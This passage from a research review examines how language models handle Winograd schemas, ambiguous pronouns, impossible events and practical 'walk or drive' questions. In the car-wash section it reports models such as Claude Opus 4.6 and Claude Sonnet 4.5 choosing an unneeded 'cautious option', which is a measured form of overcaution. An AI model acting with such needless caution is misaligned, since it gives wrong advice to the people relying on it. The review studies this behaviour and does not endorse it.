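However, the researchers had also changed the scoring. For the original questions they used Trinh and Le's partial scoring, which needs words after the blank. The paraphrases have none, so the researchers had to compare the probabilities of the candidates themselves, which can favour the more common noun. They consider the new method a better test of pronoun resolution, but acknowledge that it could explain the drop.

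A second experiment helps to separate the causes. The researchers also paraphrased 100 expert schemas, many of which are in the models' training text, and 100 WinoGrande test questions, whose answers had never been public. These are the averages for the ten models:

| Questions | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande validation | 69% | 59% |
| WinoGrande test (100) | 68% | 59% |
| Expert schemas (100) | 82% | 58% |

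The scoring changed in the same way for all three sets, so it cannot explain why the schemas lost 24 points and the others only nine. Once reworded, the schemas were no easier than WinoGrande. Their original advantage probably came from familiar wording, and perhaps also from hints that the paraphrases removed. According to *WinoWhat*, earlier researchers had found 58% of the schemas in RedPajama, a large collection of training text, and about 30% in The Pile, another such collection. It also cites *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) as evidence that accuracy drops significantly when researchers minimise the overlap between test questions and training text.

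Memorisation explains much less of the drop on WinoGrande. The Pile contains none of WinoGrande's validation questions, but the largest Pythia model, which was trained on it, still fell from 63% to 52% on the paraphrases. RedPajama contains 22 of the validation questions, all from academic papers that quote them as examples. The first Llama models, trained on RedPajama, did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the rest.

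*Hubble* (2025) put WinoGrande questions into the training text of new language models. Learning one question did not help the models answer its twin, which has the opposite answer. Scoring twins together can therefore expose memorisation when only one twin was in the training text. It does not work this way for the published schemas, because Davis's web page lists both twins with their answers.

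More recent tests with other kinds of questions also found that wording matters. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and found signs of leaked text for 13.8% of 513 sampled questions. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, six models' scores fell by an average of seven points. Scores fell most in law and ethics, by almost twenty points each, and these subjects also had high rates of leaked questions.

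But a lower score after rewording does not prove that a model had memorised the original. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases in which models failed on the original question but answered a paraphrase correctly, which memorising the original wording can't explain. Rewording the schemas also changed some of BERT's answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so some of what looks like memorisation may just be sensitivity to wording.

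### Right every time

A model that is sensitive to wording can score well on average and still be unreliable on a particular question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 18 recent models. The test contains 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. None is specifically a pronoun question. The tasks are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

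The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try. To extend the idea behind twin scoring, the researchers ran each task six times and estimated how often a model would get all four versions in a family right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, fell from 93.4% to 73.7%.

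Such a strict rule would lower the score of any system that makes occasional mistakes. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on a few tasks. When one of the top twelve models failed on a family, it usually had trouble with only one of the four versions.

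The models would probably be more reliable on ordinary sentences than they were on these tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On families without images, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97%. People answered 90.8% of the original tasks correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated tries.

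In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed the detail that the researchers had changed and either solved a well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. This type of mistake closely resembles a failure on a Winograd schema.

### Unknown words and irrelevant ones

Abdou and colleagues did not test any hand-built systems. In principle, their changes should hardly affect a program like Sharma's from 2019, which ignores verb endings, names and any extra words that are not in its stored knowledge. But its parser could still fail on a passive or an inserted clause, as Arckon's did on interrupted sentences.

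Sharma's program gives no answer when a sentence uses an unlisted synonym, such as "frail" for "weak". Other rule-based programs give a wrong answer instead, as Sharma's earlier system did when it mistook paying a price for paying college fees. Abdou and colleagues replaced the candidates with synonyms but left words like "weak" alone, so their test favored hand-built systems and exposed the weaknesses of language models. A strict matching program would probably find very few matches in the *WinoWhat* paraphrases, which rearrange whole sentences.

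A language model rarely depends on a single word in this way. Each change in wording shifts both candidates' scores a little, and the answer changes only if the combined shift is larger than the gap between them. Suppose a model gives "the man" 55% and "the son" 45%. If making both nouns plural moves six points from the first to the second, the answer changes, even though the number of people has nothing to do with who is weak.

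Adding a missing synonym to a rule-based program helps only with that word. If a language model handles one kind of sentence badly, such as passives, researchers can train it on more of them. This may help with thousands of sentences at once, but researchers have to test the model again to find out which answers changed.

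## Pronouns in ordinary text, and common sense outside pronouns

Success on Winograd schemas has not fully carried over to pronouns in ordinary text or to commonsense questions that don't involve pronouns. In 2024 a prompted model that did well on schemas lost to a more specialised system on pronouns from real text, even though researchers have generally assumed that schemas are harder. A model that can resolve a pronoun using the fact that weak people struggle to lift things would also be expected to use that fact elsewhere, but in 2026 several leading models still made mistakes on simple practical questions.

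### Pronouns from news, exams and Wikipedia

Porada and Cheung (2024) provide the clearest test of the first expectation in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*. They reasoned that if schemas are the harder problem, a system that beats another on schemas should also beat it on ordinary pronouns.

They compared the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which saw 32 worked examples in its prompt, with Maverick, which links all the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Maverick is also a fine-tuned language model, but its developers trained it on OntoNotes, a collection of news, conversations and web text in which experts had marked the references.

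To make the tests comparable, Porada and Cheung turned ordinary text into questions with two candidates. For each suitable pronoun, the right answer was the noun the pronoun refers to, and the wrong one was another person or thing mentioned in the same sentence or the two before it. In one passage, a husband comes home unexpectedly and his wife "quickly hides her lover in the closet of her bedroom". The system has to decide whether the bedroom is the wife's or the lover's.

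| Test | Type of text | Questions | Maverick | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | News, conversations, web | 1,642 | 96% | 87% |
| OntoGUM | Forums, video blogs and other genres | 236 | 90% | 84% |
| PreCo | English exams | 2,248 | 94% | 88% |
| ARRAU | News and conversations | 411 | 90% | 87% |
| GAP | Wikipedia | 832 | 88% | 77% |
| KnowRef-60K | Forum posts altered by a program | 3,061 | 87% | 73% |
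| DPR | Students' sentences | 558 | 78% | 82% |
| SuperGLUE | Schemas and similar questions | 146 | 73% | 77% |
| WSC273 (part) | Expert schemas | 180 | 71% | 82% |
| WinoGrande (part) | Crowd-written questions about people | 209 | 60% | 80% |

Maverick did better than Llama on all five sets of real text but worse on all four sets of invented sentences. It also did better on KnowRef-60K, which falls between the two kinds. A few of the differences, such as the three points on ARRAU, could be luck, but the larger ones are too big for that. Only 33 PDPs fitted the format, which is too few for a useful comparison.

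Maverick's lead on OntoNotes is less impressive than it looks, because the test passages share much of their vocabulary with its training text. A version of Maverick trained on PreCo scored 71% on OntoNotes, far below Llama. The results on PreCo and GAP are better evidence, since the version of Maverick in the table was not trained on either.

A smaller Llama model with no examples in its prompt generally beat a rule-based program from Stanford University on both kinds of text. It lost only to another learned system, which was trained on ordinary writing. Training on schemas did not substitute for training on ordinary writing. When Porada and Cheung fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on the schema collections WinoGrande and DPR, its results on the two kinds of test differed even more.

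### Why Llama did worse on the ordinary pronouns

Gender and number often settle what an ordinary pronoun refers to but never settle a schema, so Llama might have been making too little use of them. Porada and Cheung tested this by adding statements such as "The grammatical gender of 'Jim' is male" to the prompt. On 179 ARRAU questions, adding gender raised accuracy from 86% to 87%, and adding number lowered it to 85%. Adding the correct answer raised it to 99%, so the model could use the extra statements. A lack of grammatical information therefore probably doesn't explain why Llama did worse on real text, although ARRAU was the set of real text on which it trailed by the least.

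In a second experiment, Porada and Cheung combined the systems, using Maverick's answer when Maverick had linked the pronoun to more than one other expression and Llama's answer otherwise. The combination matched or beat both systems on eight of the ten tests, reaching 91% on GAP and 84% on WSC273. Maverick seems to have been better at tracking people a text mentions repeatedly, and Llama at resolving references to someone the text rarely mentions. Most schemas are too short to test how well a system tracks repeated mentions.

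Porada also suggests that schemas happen to suit language models. The right answer in a schema is the noun that makes more sense in place of the pronoun, and choosing it is close to predicting missing words, which models learn to do in pretraining. In ordinary text, the likelier wording can be the wrong answer. "The closet of her lover's bedroom" is a natural phrase, but it isn't what the passage about the wife means. This explanation is plausible, but neither the paper nor the thesis tests it.

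Datasets also differ in what they count as a reference to the same thing. Porada's thesis cites a PreCo passage that mentions trees in general twice. PreCo's annotators linked the two mentions, but under the OntoNotes rules they would normally not be linked, so a system trained on OntoNotes loses credit on PreCo for following a different convention. Such differences probably matter less in the table, where one of two candidates is always right.

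In a 2025 thesis, Porada repeats the 2024 experiments without newer models and expects larger models to do better, so current models may have caught up with Maverick. But the results show that the ranking on schemas can reverse on real text.

### Sentences with no right answer

Every schema has a right answer, so a high score doesn't show whether a model detects when a pronoun could refer to either person. In *CORRECT-DETECT*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,930 sentences from an earlier dataset. About half strongly favour one reading, such as "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question." The others are ambiguous, such as "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him."

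The researchers tried several instructions with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In each pair of figures below, the first is the share of clear sentences the model resolved correctly, and the second is the share of ambiguous sentences it recognised as ambiguous.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the sentence and question | 87.7%, 22.9% | 90.3%, 3.7% |
| Answer "Ambiguous" if the question is ambiguous | 41.9%, 83.4% | 86.2%, 5.5% |
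| Stop to consider whether there is enough context | 37.3%, 89.7% | 61.5%, 44.4% |
| Think step by step about who it could be | 17.1%, 93.3% | 42.9%, 75.2% |

Whenever a model identified more of the ambiguous sentences, it also labeled more of the clear ones as ambiguous. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, did no better. It resolved 42% of the clear sentences and identified 73% of the ambiguous ones under the second instruction, compared with 36% and 84% under the third.

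The models showed some ability to tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones. If a model called sentences ambiguous at random and resolved all the others correctly, its two scores would add up to 100. GPT-4o's add up to 127 at best, o3's to about 121 and Llama's to 118. The instructions mostly changed how readily the models answered "ambiguous", and did much less to improve their ability to tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

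People scored 76.8% on clear sentences and 78.5% on unclear ones, a total of 155. Shore and colleagues present this as the balance that models fail to reach. But people could answer "probably Matthew", which the researchers counted as correct for a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity in an unclear one. If only "definitely" counts as resolving a clear sentence, the first score falls to 50.9% and the total to 129, barely above GPT-4o's. The study is good evidence that a model's accuracy on clear pronouns is a poor guide to how it handles unclear ones, but weaker evidence that people are much better than models at both.

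Irrelevant details affected the models more than people. Given the same instructions as the human participants, GPT-4o gave the exact expected answer for 52% of the clear sentences about men and 35% of those about women, compared with 53% and 49% for people. The wording of the question had an even larger effect. Llama resolved 90% of the clear sentences when asked an ordinary question, such as who wanted to ask something, but only 40% when asked who "he" was referring to, partly because it sometimes answered with a famous person or a literary character.

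### Reasons, and events that cannot happen

A model can also choose the right noun without being able to recognise why it is right. *WinoWhy* (2020), by Hongming Zhang, Xinran Zhao and Yangqiu Song, collected people's reasons for their answers to the schemas and tested whether models could tell them from similar but wrong reasons. *WinoLogic* (2021) used statements of common sense that were enough to settle a schema, as confirmed by theorem provers, which are programs that check logical proofs. Language models that did well on the schemas struggled with both tests. These models were of BERT's generation and could not write out an explanation as current models do.

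An answer that comes with an explanation is not necessarily more likely to be right, either. In Shore and colleagues' study, GPT-4o sometimes explained its answer without being asked. On clear sentences, it was right 30% of the time when it gave an explanation and 45% when it didn't, probably because it tended to explain its answers on sentences that were harder for it.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested a more basic kind of knowledge, the difference between an unlikely event and an impossible one. The study compared the probabilities that 35 models assigned to sentences differing in one word. In one set, a doctor, a patient, a guest, a medication or a stamp discovers the cure for a disease. It is unlikely that a guest would discover a cure, but impossible for a medication to do so.

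The table shows how often the version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights gave the possible sentence the higher probability. Each type had 154 English pairs.

| Possible word | Impossible word | Possible sentence scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor (typical) | Stamp | 100% |
| Doctor (typical) | Medication | 98% |
| Patient (unlikely, related to the topic) | Medication | 79% |
| Guest (unlikely, unrelated) | Stamp | 79% |
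| Guest (unlikely, unrelated) | Medication | 31% |

The model was almost always right when the possible event was also the typical one, but it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time when the impossible word suited the topic better. None of the 35 models did better than chance in these harder cases, and the results in Mandarin were similar. Larger models were no better. Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion weights got 17% right, and Pythia, a family of models released at many stages of training, did no better than chance at any size or stage.

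Michaelov and colleagues measured the probability that the models assigned to each sentence and did not ask them any questions, so the results do not prove that the models would answer that a medication could make a discovery. "Medication" is a likely word in a sentence about curing a disease even if the sentence makes no sense. The largest model had about 14 billion weights, and all the models had only general pretraining, so the study provides little evidence about current chat models.

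It bears directly on Trinh and Le's method for schemas, which treats the likelier sentence as the true one. Schemas have twins and a rule against word associations to guard against this problem. Other text has no such safeguards, so the word that fits the topic may not be the one that makes the sentence true.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? Many chat models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

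Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that the answer "drive" is also ambiguous evidence. A model may have inferred that the car has to be there, or it may tend to answer "drive" to questions of this type. They therefore wrote pairs of questions, much like the twins of a schema. If the writer is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, the better answer is to walk.

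Their main test has 100 such pairs. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the answer to each version. The researchers asked ten models every question seven times. The table gives results for five of those models, in the versions available in July 2026. The "cautious option" is the one the unstated requirement calls for, such as driving.

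| | Chose the cautious option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 90.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93.3% |

All ten models were more likely to act on a requirement that did not apply than to miss one that did. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the cautious option when it was necessary, but on 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose that option for both versions of the question. A test without the second version of each question would have ranked it first instead of fourth. The best model did about as well as the raters, though the raters' score is slightly inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters agreed.

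The hardest problems were still those like the original car wash, in which an object had to be at the destination. The ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on these, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time.

A separate experiment helps explain these mistakes. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive". Distance should make no difference, because the car has to be there. Yet the preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Mentioning the car wash only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. At 100 metres this shift was too small to make six of the models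 choose driving, and they switched somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres. The seventh answered correctly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

A hand-written rule that the car must be at the car wash would have ruled out walking. In these models, that requirement was one of several influences, and a familiar cue such as a short distance could outweigh it.

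Instructions did little to help. The researchers tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved results, by about four points. One prompt asked the model to list the necessary conditions first. Another prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1, an older model, choose the cautious option unnecessarily 31 points more often.

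### Did solving the schemas show common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that a good score on the Winograd schemas did not show general common sense, partly because a fine-tuned model may be unable to use what it knows for anything except pronouns. They also described the schemas as a test for programs that claim to have solved pronoun resolution, but Porada and Cheung's results showed that a good score does not guarantee that a program can resolve pronouns in ordinary text.

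The argument about fine-tuning is strongest for a model like RoBERTa. Training on WinoGrande taught it to choose which of two nouns fills a blank, but it would have needed separate training to give advice about a car wash, so its 90% on the expert schemas is evidence of only the first skill.

The prompted models that came later are harder to dismiss. Nobody fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4.5 specifically for WinoGrande, yet it did very well on it and can also answer practical questions that have nothing to do with pronouns. The best models of late 2026 also got nearly all the simple tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single try. A trick specific to pronouns cannot explain success on such different tasks, so these models must have some everyday knowledge that they can apply in more than one way.

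Performance across this range of tasks, rather than on the schemas, supports the claim that current general models have a good deal of usable common sense. A schema score only roughly predicts how a model will do elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on WinoGrande but scored almost eight points below the raters on Li and colleagues' questions. Most of its errors there came from unnecessary caution, which would not have shown up on pronoun questions.
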